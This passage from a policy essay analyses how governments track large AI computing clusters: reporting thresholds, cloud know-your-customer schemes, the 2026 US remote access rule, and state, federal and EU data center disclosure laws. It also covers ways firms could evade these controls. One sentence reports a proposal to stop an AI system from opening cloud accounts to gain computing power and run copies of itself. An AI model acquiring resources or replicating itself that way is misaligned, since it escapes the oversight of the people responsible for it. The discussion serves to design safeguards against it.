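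Under the order's single-site test, an owner with 95,000 H100s in each of two data centers had nothing to report. Such an owner may not have been trying to avoid reporting. Power and cooling limits are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centers (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*), and Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join sites in different regions. A single-site test written in 2023 would therefore miss more of the largest systems each year.

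Testing the network speed between sites instead does little to stop an owner who wants to avoid reporting. Suppose two sites are training a model with a trillion parameters and exchange updates of two bytes per parameter. Each exchange is 16 trillion bits, which takes 53 seconds at 300 Gbit/s. If a training step takes 20 seconds and the sites exchange updates after each one, they spend most of their time waiting. But if each site does 500 steps on its own before exchanging updates, they wait 53 seconds for about every 10,000 seconds of training, or half a percent of the time. At 25 Gbit/s, they would still wait only 6 percent of the time. Training methods of this kind exist, although the model may learn somewhat less from the same amount of computing.

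The same trick could undermine the MIRI limit. Sixteen H100s need two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations, but eight such groups, with about $4 million worth of chips in total, could reach that total together in three months if the slow links between them didn't reduce their speed. The memory limit is a partial defense. A common form of 16-bit training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a group with 1,280 GB can train a model of at most 80 billion parameters. To train a larger one, it would have to split the model with other groups, which takes much faster links. Beyond that, the draft relies on legal bans against splitting up chips to avoid the definition and rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring.

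The 2026 remote access rule adds up computing across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The definition depends on how the facilities work together, and sets no minimum network speed that operators could stay under to avoid it. It is also vague. Large cloud providers routinely move work and copy data between sites, so much of a provider's network might count as one linked whole. The firm advises operators to check whether the definition applies to them and to consider keeping computing for customers from the listed countries separate from everyone else's.

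It is also unclear whether the 12,000,000 TPP limit applies to each company separately or to all companies from the listed countries combined. Morrison Foerster describes computing supplied to "companies" from those countries, while the law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), describes computing supplied to "an entity". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses both wordings in its introduction. If eight unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at one site, their combined use is 12.7 million TPP, which is over the limit, but each uses only 1.6 million, which is far below it. BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of aggregation.

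Linking sites doesn't catch a customer that splits its rentals among companies. Ten unrelated cloud providers could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese developer without any of them reaching the limit. Somebody would need to see all ten providers' customer lists to add up the rentals.

For reports by owners, the simplest defense against splitting is to add up everything the owner has. The Diffusion Rule's annual limit for small buyers counted all shipments from all sellers to one buyer, so a buyer could not avoid it by dividing an order among ten suppliers or ten warehouses. Dividing the order among ten subsidiaries might have worked, since BIS described the limit as applying to each individual buyer. For the largest data center operators, BIS counted the chips of parent companies and subsidiaries together, and a reporting rule would need to do the same.

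Aggregating by owner brings in companies whose chips are scattered over many small sites and could not easily be used together to train a large model. The added burden on them seems small because they already keep inventories of their chips, and a rule could use the owner's total to decide who reports but require details only for sites above some lower size. The network test would then matter much less, and BIS would not have to guess which sites an owner might connect later.

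### Capacity as a stand-in for risk

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected to any threshold based on computing power. It argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* that computing power is a poor measure of a model's risk, because some models that took enormous computing power may be harmless, while others that took less may perform better and be more dangerous. It wanted BIS to base thresholds on performance and update them as capabilities change. It pointed out that the AI Safety Institute, also part of the Commerce Department, had drafted guidelines in July 2024 that assess risk by testing what a model can do.

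Good evidence supports the objection. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a twenty-fifth of the order's threshold for models. On the same assumptions as before, a cluster of 101,000 H100s could perform that many operations in 11 hours, and a cluster of 760 could do so in two months. An early-warning system with a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would not have detected the hardware needed to train such a model.

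But the proposed remedy, performance tests, suits models but not clusters. A cluster has no performance to test until somebody has trained a model on it, and by then the early warning has lost most of its value. A company about to take control of 100,000 chips couldn't use such a test to find out whether it has to report them. Capacity is one of the few things an owner can state before the cluster is switched on. For reporting models, performance tests could sensibly replace the 10²⁶ threshold or supplement it, as the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model already did by referring to performance at dangerous tasks.

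The objection is also weaker when the government isn't trying to predict risk. One of BIS's aims was to learn how many American companies had the hardware to develop advanced models, so it needed to measure capacity. The Center itself agreed that data on the industry would help the government understand the industry's capabilities and weaknesses. Export officers are in a similar position, because the law restricts the chips regardless of how their owners use them.

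If the aim is early warning, lowering the threshold would answer the objection, but a government would have to collect many more reports. To see every cluster that could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 within two months, it would need reports from clusters as small as about 760 H100-equivalents. On the rough estimate above, that means 1,800 clusters instead of a few dozen, and the great majority would be doing nothing of interest. A threshold that covers only the largest clusters makes more sense if the aim is to watch the few companies that could build the most capable models first, but it gives no assurance about what smaller developers will be able to build a year or two later.

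## Customer checks by cloud providers

Reports by owners would leave out companies that rent nearly all of their computing, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, no matter how low the threshold was. They would also leave out Chinese companies that rent chips they can't legally buy. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* describes how Megaspeed International filled data centers in Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars and rented them to large Chinese technology companies. A list of owners might have included Megaspeed, but not those customers.

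The company that rents out the chips knows more because it signs a contract with the customer, collects the payments and meters the use. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would require the company to confirm who the customer is and who controls the customer, as banks do before opening an account, and sometimes to report this to the government.

### A scheme borrowed from banking

In 2023 American cloud providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim proposed such a duty in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Microsoft had already suggested something similar.

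The scheme applies only above a threshold, so providers can ignore ordinary customers. Egan and Heim would set the threshold as a total number of operations, because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. An H100 that sustains about 10¹⁵ operations per second does 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in an hour. A customer would reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Biden's order required developers to report a model, after about 28 million chip-hours. A threshold in operations per second would miss a customer that did the same work more slowly on a smaller cluster.

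A running total has two drawbacks, though. First, it also grows when a customer is only using finished models. Egan and Heim's scheme excludes that use, so the provider has to distinguish it from training. Second, a customer crosses the threshold only near the end of a training run. To get an early warning, a provider would have to check customers when it signs any contract large enough to reach the threshold.

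The provider identifies customers above the threshold, looks for signs of fraud and keeps records. Egan and Heim add in a footnote that the customer should be a legitimate legal entity, partly to prevent an AI system from opening an account to acquire computing power for itself, for example to run copies of itself.

The provider would report only customers that match "high-risk" profiles written by the government, whereas Biden's order required reports from all owners above the threshold. Most customer records would stay with the provider, which would limit the intrusion on privacy, but the government would learn only about the kinds of customer it had thought to describe.

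The Commerce Department would design the scheme with industry, revise the threshold as training becomes more efficient, enforce the rules, and order providers to refuse particular customers. Egan and Heim also suggest barring companies on the Entity List, the government's list of restricted foreign parties, from renting computing above the threshold. They want other countries to adopt matching rules, since customers could otherwise rent elsewhere.

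They oppose a blanket ban on renting to Chinese companies, which a bill in Congress proposed in July 2023. The United States can't take back a chip it has exported or control how the buyer uses it, whereas a provider can see how much computing a customer uses and shut off access at any time. A ban would remove this control and push Chinese customers toward domestic chips or other suppliers. The argument is good but limited, because shutting off access doesn't undo what the customer has already computed. If a Chinese developer has finished training a model and downloaded the weights, the provider can't stop the developer from using it.

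### What else a provider could do

Heim and colleagues extended the idea in 2024 by describing four roles for cloud providers. As a securer, a provider protects its customers' model weights and data from theft. As a record keeper, it stores basic data on how much computing each customer uses, so that investigators can later trace a harmful model to a real company. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and some of what they say about their work. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off customers that break the rules. Airlines are probably the nearest comparison, since they have to keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding.

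The verifier role would fill a gap in the 2024 reporting proposal by letting BIS check developers' answers. If a developer told BIS that a training run had used 8 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the reporting threshold, BIS could check that figure against the cloud provider's billing records. This check would work less well for a company that trains on its own chips. Heim and colleagues therefore argue that an AI company should not escape the duties by calling its computing internal.

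Enforcement is harder because it requires a provider to act against its own customers. Microsoft and Amazon have invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic and earn a lot from renting them computing power. Such a provider has little reason to look for violations or cut off service on its own initiative. But it could still carry out a clear government order, so enforcement seems workable if officials make the decisions.

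### The January 2024 proposal on foreign customers

The US Commerce Department proposed a rule on January 29, 2024 that would have put part of this into law. It would have required American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the official term for rented computing, to run a Customer Identification Program. Heim and colleagues call the program essentially know-your-customer (KYC) checks for foreign customers. They would extend it to American customers who use frontier-scale computing, because American developers can also produce dangerous models.

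Providers would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, and means and source of payment. They would also have logged the IP addresses from which the customer used the account, with dates and times. They would have identified the customer's beneficial owners, defined as individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or own at least 25 percent of it. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used.

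Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the proposal had no minimum size, so it covered even a foreigner renting one small server for a few dollars a month. It had no minimum because the identity checks came from an older concern about hackers who attack American targets from rented American machines. Providers would also have had to ask every customer enough questions to find out which ones were foreign.

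Each provider would have kept its customers' details and sent Commerce only a description of its program and an annual certification. But a provider that learned a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks would have had 15 days to report it, including the customer's identity and the estimated number of operations. Biden's order set the interim threshold for these reports at 10²⁶ operations on a cluster with a peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which very few foreign customers could have rented.

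Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run the same identity checks. The American provider would have had to make sure they did, and to end its relationship with any that didn't.

Commerce took comments on the proposed rule until April 29, 2024, but had not finalized it when Biden left office and apparently has not done so since. The identity checks have a firmer legal basis than the training reports because they rest on an order that Trump signed on January 19, 2021. His later revocation of Biden's order did not affect it. Commerce could probably finalize the identity checks under that order, but it would need a new legal basis for the training reports.

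### The 2026 remote access rule

For most of this period, a company needed a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese customer, but not to rent the customer the same chips in a Malaysian data center. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to January 2009, when BIS advised that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to export rules, advice it reaffirmed in 2014. BIS took a similar view of software. A foreigner who uses a program on an American server has not received an export if they cannot download the program and do not receive any code or controlled technology.

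BIS's 2026 guidance on sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies covered buying chips but did little about renting them. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* points out that the guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had.

The interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 goes much further, though it still does not treat renting as an export. A company needs a license to ship advanced chips abroad if it knows they will go into a data center that rents out more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing (about 760 H100s) to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. A customer counts as based there if its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, is there. The Bureau of Industry and Security will consider applications case by case.

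The license requirement can also begin after the chips arrive, if a data center abroad starts renting that much computing to such customers. Its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must then get a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale, and that the rule still covers chips built into foreign-made equipment. As with the 2024 reporting proposal, the owner and the operator may each expect the other to file.

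The rule probably does not cover data centers in the United States. BIS describes its target as foreign data centers, and moving chips from a warehouse in Texas to a data center in Virginia is not an export. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could therefore need a license for computing in Malaysia but not for the same amount in Virginia. This gap is less worrying because American authorities can question a provider in Virginia and order it to hand over records. But without something like the January 2024 proposal, the provider has no general duty to collect those records.

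Whether a license is needed depends on what the seller or data center knows. Export rules define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate failure to ask. BIS also says that data centers and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. The rule thus creates a KYC duty indirectly, because a data center has to check its customers to find out whether it needs a license. The data center has no separate duty to send BIS a customer list, so BIS learns about a customer mainly when somebody applies for a license or when BIS investigates.

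BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show, from the license requirement. It says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters because large Chinese internet companies run such systems on a huge scale and also develop AI models. A data center would need to keep checking what a customer is computing, because the customer could switch the same chips to a language model overnight. Billing records would not reveal the switch. Data on memory and network use might, since recommender systems and language models tend to use the hardware differently, but a customer could try to disguise the pattern.

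Data centers that were already serving the listed customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", presumably meaning trouble buying more American chips. The license must be granted by then, so a data center that has applied could still miss the deadline because BIS was slow. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable. The comment period closes on January 19, 2027, four weeks before the license deadline, which leaves BIS little time to change the terms.

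The rule's origins raise some doubt about how vigorously the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will enforce it. BIS normally drafts such rules itself, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote this one, according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's new term for AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by TechSpot, took this as evidence that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule until the White House forced it to accept it. Commerce now has to review the licenses and investigate evasion.

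### Tracing a customer to its ultimate parent

To apply the rule, a data center operator has to find each large customer's ultimate parent. It would typically ask for the customer's registration documents and a list of shareholders, then do the same for every shareholder that is a company, until it reaches a company that no other company controls. It would then find out where that company is headquartered, check the names it found against lists of restricted parties, and have the customer certify the answers and promise to report changes.

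A company can control a customer even if its economic share is below 50 percent. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60 percent of a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns 60 percent of a customer in Singapore. The Shanghai company's economic share of the customer is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. But it can outvote the other owners at both levels, so it controls the customer and is probably its ultimate parent. A data center that multiplied the percentages and looked for a result above 50 would wrongly clear the customer.

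Conversely, a company could be entirely Chinese-owned without having a Chinese parent, for example if it were run from Singapore and five unrelated Chinese investors each owned 20 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells data center operators to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries, so they would have to find these investors. But the license requirement depends on headquarters, so the investors' stakes would probably not trigger it. A cautious operator might still treat the stakes as a warning sign and ask more questions.

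Since 2018, American banks have had to identify each individual who owns at least 25 percent of a business customer, plus one person who runs it. A large, publicly traded Chinese company may have no shareholder with a stake that big. A bank-style check on its Singapore subsidiary could therefore identify only an executive, whereas a search for the ultimate parent would identify the Chinese company. The January 2024 proposal used the bank-style definition, which is better suited to finding criminals than to enforcing export controls.

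Ownership can also change during a contract, so a cloud provider that checks it only at the start is clearly doing too little. If a Chinese company bought a Singapore customer halfway through a two-year rental, the data center could need a license even though no chips had moved. Banking regulators are reconsidering how often to ask about ownership. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) covers a proposal from the Treasury's financial crimes bureau that would change the frequency of collection, among other things.

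### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would let BIS regulate renting directly. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), BIS could require licenses for remote access to controlled items and impose penalties, as it already does for exports. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that the government would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

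The bill mainly gives BIS a power, and BIS would still have to decide which chips, customers and amounts to cover. Supporters sometimes describe the bill as if it would end Chinese access by itself. For example, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, claims that foreign adversaries could no longer reach chips they are barred from acquiring physically.

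The November rule does only part of what the bill was meant to do. The bill would let BIS regulate rentals from data centers inside the United States, and BIS would no longer have to rely on conditions attached to chip shipments. BIS would also have a stronger defense if a company challenged the November rule as, in effect, a regulation of cloud services.

The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, as Latham & Watkins reported after the House vote. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, shows no later action. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

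### One rental under each regime

Suppose a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai wants to rent 1,000 H100s. It goes to a reseller in Thailand, which gets the computing from an American cloud provider. The provider owns the chips and keeps them in its own data center in Malaysia. At the rate assumed above, 1,000 H100s could perform 4 × 10²⁴ operations, the number used to train DeepSeek-R1, in about seven weeks, so export officials would care about this rental.

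| Regime | What it would require | What United States officials would learn |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 reporting proposal | A report from the American owner, but only if the chips belong to a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second | That the cluster exists, without the customer's name |
| Egan and Heim's scheme, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Checks and records only if the rental could last more than three years | Nothing, unless the customer passes the threshold and matches a high-risk profile |
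| January 2024 proposal | The reseller identifies the customer and its beneficial owners and keeps the records | Nothing at first, though the records would exist for investigators |
| 2026 remote access rule | A license, because 1,000 H100s come to 15.8 million TPP, unless the customer runs only a recommender system | The customer, its parent and its stated purpose, if somebody applies |
| Remote Access Security Act | Nothing until BIS writes rules under it | Nothing yet |

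Only the 2026 rule would probably bring this rental to the government's attention, and it is the only one of the five in force. Egan and Heim's scheme would cover the rental if its threshold were much lower. The customer would reach a threshold of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, but many university groups and small companies would reach it too.

The January 2024 proposal depended on the provider's nationality, while the 2026 rule follows the chips across borders. If the chips in this case were in Virginia, the 2026 rule would probably not apply, but the January 2024 proposal still would. If a Malaysian company owned the chips and had no American provider behind it, the reverse would be true. A government that wanted to cover both situations would need both approaches.

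The customer could also rent 500 chips at each of two unconnected data centers. Each site would supply it with 7.9 million TPP, well under the limit. This may not work if the data centers count as linked or have other customers from the listed countries.

### Resellers, shell companies and split orders

In the example, the American provider knows how much computing the reseller's account uses but may not know the customer's name, while the reseller knows the name but may have only a rough idea of the use. A second reseller would make this problem worse. To address it, the January 2024 proposal made the American provider answerable for its resellers. The 2026 rule covers "direct or indirect access", so a data center can't simply treat the Thai reseller as its final customer. Both approaches rely on the reseller's honesty, but the provider has strong leverage because it can cut off the computing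 that the reseller sells.

A shell company is harder to detect. The Shanghai company could pay a Singaporean to set up a firm in his own name with no Chinese shareholders, much as smugglers do to disguise chip purchases. A provider that checks only documents will rarely discover such an arrangement.

Suspicious customers are easier to spot, however, when they rent many chips, because the bill is large. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, 1,000 H100s cost about $22 million a year. A new firm with two employees and no products has no obvious use for that much computing and no obvious way to pay for it. A provider that asks where the money comes from and logs where users connect from has a decent chance of noticing such a firm, although users can hide their location. Customer checks are therefore more promising for large AI rentals than for banks, which have to pick out suspicious accounts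 among millions of small ones, but the checks are much less promising for rentals of 50 chips.

Egan and Heim want providers to share information with each other and with the government to catch customers that split an order among several providers. They also ask the government to publish guidance on how providers can do this without violating antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Sharing would help against a customer that uses one name everywhere, but if a customer used a different shell company at each provider, somebody would first have to connect the shells, perhaps through a common bank account.

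Customers might also pay for answers from a model that somebody else runs instead of renting chips. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider. The 2026 rule applies to computing supplied "to or for" a listed company, which might include running a model on that company's behalf. BIS should clarify this in the final version, because running models uses a large share of the world's AI computing.

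### Foreign providers and lost business

American KYC rules for American providers would not apply to a Malaysian provider with its own chips. Heim and colleagues therefore regard adoption by many countries as essential, since AI work could otherwise move to wherever oversight is weakest. The 2026 rule relies instead on American control of the chips. A Malaysian provider that ignores it risks losing access to the next generation of Nvidia hardware, which is a serious threat to a company that rents out the latest chips.

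BIS also wants other governments to help stop evasion. It says it will monitor countries that tolerate it and consider import restrictions or new license requirements for them. Under the same rule, sellers already need licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the seller files certain reports.

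This pressure has little effect on providers that use smuggled or Huawei chips, and it is difficult to apply inside China. The January 2026 Federal Register rule on chip sales to China requires the final recipient to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. American officials are therefore depending on Chinese companies to turn away customers, such as military suppliers, that the Chinese government may want them to serve, so I would put little weight on these checks.

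The most common economic objection is that customers will leave. Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that a blanket ban could shrink the American share of the cloud market and reduce demand for the American hardware behind it. They proposed checking only the largest users instead. Heim and colleagues expect only limited effects on competition because the customers being checked run jobs costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so the price of an identity check is trivial by comparison.

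That reply deals better with the cost of the checks than with the effects of turning customers away. A data center that has built its business on Chinese customers, as Megaspeed did, could lose most of its revenue under the 2026 rule. Its Chinese customers would then have more reason to buy Huawei chips, whose use American officials can't see at all. Supporters of the rule can answer that Chinese companies rent American chips abroad because they can't get enough good ones at home, so many of them would have to make do with less computing for some years. Both effects are likely, and which is larger depends mostly on how quickly Huawei can increase production, which customer checks don't slow.

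## Public disclosure through energy, water and siting laws

Cloud providers, and sometimes BIS, hold the records from customer checks, so residents and journalists can't see them. Electricity, water and land-use laws could make some of the same facts public, including where a data center is and who runs it, though they weren't written with AI safety in mind. These laws apply to buildings, regardless of the nationality of the company that owns the chips. The 2024 reporting proposal might have missed a Singaporean company's cluster in Texas, but that cluster would still need a grid connection and local permits.

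### California's AB 1577

California enacted Assembly Bill 1577 on September 21, 2026. It covers data centers with an electrical capacity of 10 megawatts or more, enough for very roughly 7,000 H100s. That threshold is far below the 101,000 H100s in Biden's order. The law applies whether or not a data center is used for AI, so it also covers those that run only ordinary web servers.

The final text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026), requires a data center to file with the state's Energy Commission when it first receives power and after any substantive change. The filing must give the data center's name, addresses, start date, floor area and expected peak capacity, plus the operator's name and contact details. At least once a year, the data center must also submit monthly figures for its maximum load, total energy use, fuel burned on site and the installed capacity of its computing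 equipment in kilowatts, which is the closest the law comes to measuring computing power.

The January and June drafts would have required the names of both the owner and the operator. The final law requires only the name of the "owner or operator", which it defines as whoever oversees daily operations for the whole facility, regardless of who rents space or keeps equipment there. If the hypothetical Malaysian cluster described earlier were in California, the Energy Commission would learn the name of the Singaporean operator, but not those of the landlord, the American owner of the chips or the Indonesian customer.

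The commission will publish the filings each year only in anonymized, aggregated form. The law forbids it to reveal personal information or the energy use of "a specific data center customer", but otherwise leaves California's public records law in place. A journalist could therefore ask for the list of names and addresses, and the commission would probably have to release it unless an operator could show that an exemption applied, such as the one for trade secrets. An operator would have trouble showing that a street address is a trade secret, because the building is visible from the road.

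It is less clear whether a journalist could get the energy figures for one building. "Data center customer" most naturally means a tenant, in which case the total for a building with many tenants isn't protected. The January version used "utility customer", which would have protected the building's total too.

Companies applying for a permit to build a data center must also give the city or county estimates of the facility's annual energy use, on-site power generation and noise. The law exempts publicly owned facilities and those that telephone, cable and internet companies use to provide service to the public. It sets no fine of its own and no procedure for checking the estimates.

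An electricity disclosure bill by Bauer-Kahan, the author of AB 1577, failed in 2025. CalMatters (2025) reported that Governor Newsom vetoed a separate bill on water reporting that year because he did not yet know how it would affect companies and their customers. AB 1577 passed after the legislature weakened it considerably. The version introduced in January 2026 covered facilities with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment and required monthly reports that included water use. The final law does not require any water data, so it is of little use to residents worried about their wells.

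### Bills in other states

Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) collects 17 bills from 15 states as of mid-March 2026, including AB 1577. Many of the others have probably died in committee, as most state bills do, but they still show what legislators want to know. Eight of the 17 call for reporting peak water use as well as totals, because a town's water system has to meet demand on the hottest day of the year.

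Colorado's bill would have gone further than California's law in publishing data. It covered new data centers with a peak load above 30 megawatts, and a state department would have compiled their annual reports and published the compilation on a public website. A second California bill would have required operators to estimate their water use, under penalty of perjury, before applying for a business license. Indiana's bill would have required a permit to operate a data center.

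Virginia's bill would have let a state board collect water withdrawal figures from anyone, not just data centers, who took more than 10,000 gallons a day on average in any month, with a separate rule for farms. Such a law covers a data center with its own well but not one that buys water from the town.

Texas is the main exception to the lack of interest in who owns data centers. On August 3, 2026, Governor Abbott ordered the state's utility regulator and grid operator to audit data centers that are waiting for a grid connection. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the audit covers ownership, incentives, power and water. Texas officials have a practical reason to ask about ownership, because speculative developers may request power for sites they never build. They also have good leverage, since a company that refuses to answer risks losing its place in the queue.

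### Bills in Congress

Two bills in the U.S. Congress would each require disclosure 180 days in advance, but they count from very different dates.

Representative LaMonica McIver's *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies to give at least 180 days' notice before the first "definitive step" toward an AI data center, such as signing a power contract or applying for final site approval. They would have to announce the location, the resources needed and the estimated environmental impact to local elected officials and in a press release. They would also have to send mail to residents and put up signs at the site. The bill has no minimum size, so a university's AI computer room might be covered.

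McIver's bill handles divided ownership better than the 2024 reporting proposal did. Its definition of "owner" includes anyone who holds title to the computing assets, and all the developers, owners and operators of a site must issue one joint announcement. At a site like Abilene, Crusoe and Oracle could not each leave the announcement to the other. However, the bill doesn't explicitly require the announcement to name the companies responsible for it, and a special-purpose subsidiary could sign it. A customer that only rents computing has no duty under the bill.

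Developers would object that announcing a site six months before buying it would lead the seller to raise the price. The bill partly avoids this problem, because a land purchase counts as a definitive step only if the land is already zoned or designated for an AI data center. A developer could therefore buy farmland without announcing it, then announce the project before seeking permits. Residents would still hear about the project before construction, but after the company had paid for the land.

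Senator Warner's data center bill, S.5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require operators of sites that draw 25 megawatts or more to file estimates 180 days before opening and a report every year after that. By the time the estimates are due, the building is nearly finished. The reports would cover monthly water and electricity use, peak demand, emissions, backup generators and long-term power contracts. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would publish them online. This would give the public much more information than AB 1577 does.

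Warner's bill would also let officials check the reports by asking the electric or water utility for the same information. An operator that knowingly filed a false report could be fined up to $100,000 a day, although King & Spalding points out that the bill doesn't identify a federal regulator to collect the fines. States could choose to receive the reports and enforce the rules themselves.

The bill exempts data centers used only by the federal government and has special rules for those that also serve other customers. Operators of these mixed sites would report only what the White House budget office required after consulting the intelligence agencies. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all sell cloud services to the government, so a good share of the biggest commercial sites could fall under the special rules.

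A third bill, from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer, would require AI data centers larger than 50 megawatts to report their environmental impact to the EPA each year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Like the Remote Access Security Act, all three bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends.

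### Federal energy surveys

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, is likely to collect facility-level data before any of those bills could take effect. On November 27, 2026, it proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872, of every American data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 respondents. One megawatt can power roughly 700 H100s, so the threshold is close to that of the 2026 remote access rule. However, most of the 1,400 sites probably hold few or no AI chips.

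A campus of several buildings that share power and cooling must also report, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Splitting a cluster among neighboring buildings would therefore not bring it below the threshold.

EIA has not published the survey questions. Earlier in the year it ran three voluntary pilots, for which it identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC area. EIA (2026) announced in March that the pilot questionnaire covered "server metrics" as well as power and cooling. If the final survey includes server metrics, it could come closer to counting chips than any of the other American schemes.

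It is also unsettled whether companies will have to answer. EIA told two senators in April that it planned a mandatory survey, according to Senator Warren's office (2026), but the November notice doesn't specify. EIA has reason to be careful about procedure because its 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners, conducted under emergency powers, was halted, as Kearney notes in a report on the pilots. Comments on the new survey close on January 26, 2027, and EIA plans to run it later that year.

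EIA would collect the answers under a 2018 confidentiality law that restricts their use to statistics. The public would see only totals, and export officers at BIS couldn't search the answers for a suspicious site, even though the government would hold a fairly complete list of large American data centers.

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, may reveal more about single sites. The law is mainly about permits and grid costs, and it covers AI data centers and cryptocurrency mines, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). It also requires utilities to report their electricity sales to data centers separately, according to a Senate fact sheet cited in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). They will report these sales on Form 861, an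 existing EIA survey whose results EIA publishes for each utility. For a rural utility that serves only one data center, the published figure would be that data center's consumption, unless EIA withholds it.

Federal regulators have also approved a requirement that utilities list customers using 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads. 商傳媒 links this standard to PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. Utilities are better placed to report than owners because they already meter the power and have little reason to hide a customer.

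### The European Union's scheme

The European Union began earlier and set a lower threshold. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough to power a few hundred H100s. Owners and operators had to file their first reports by September 2024 and now file every May.

Under the directive, national governments must require data center owners and operators to publish each center's name, owner and operator, municipality, installed power, and energy and water use, except where the law protects business secrets. The same companies also send detailed figures to a European database, but a 2024 regulation requires the European Commission and national governments to keep the entries for individual data centers confidential and publish only totals. Anyone who wants to know about one site has to look for the company's own publication,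 and a company that cites business secrecy may publish very little.

Only about a third of the data centers that should have reported in the scheme's first round did so. The rate may improve, because the scheme was new and enforcement was up to national governments. A register of AI clusters could still face the same problem, since most of these data centers failed to report even though they are large buildings with grid connections and known addresses.

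### What a computing report would still need

The table compares the main schemes against the five things a report on an AI cluster would need to include. It covers what the filer must provide, whether or not the public can see it.

| Field needed | AB 1577 | McIver's bill | S.5054 | EIA-872 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | **Missing** | Probably, in the joint announcement | **Missing** | Questions not published | **Missing** (owner of the data center only) |
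| Site | Address | Location | Not listed, but operators must give figures for each site | Site characteristics, in the pilots | Municipality |
| Power | Peak load and installed computing equipment | Estimated resources | Monthly use and peak demand | Electricity use | Installed power and energy use |
| Chips | **Missing** | **Missing** | **Missing** | Perhaps, under "server metrics" | **Missing** |
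| Customers | **Missing** | **Missing** | **Missing** | Questions not published | **Missing** |
| Status, December 2026 | Law | Bill | Bill | Proposed | In force |

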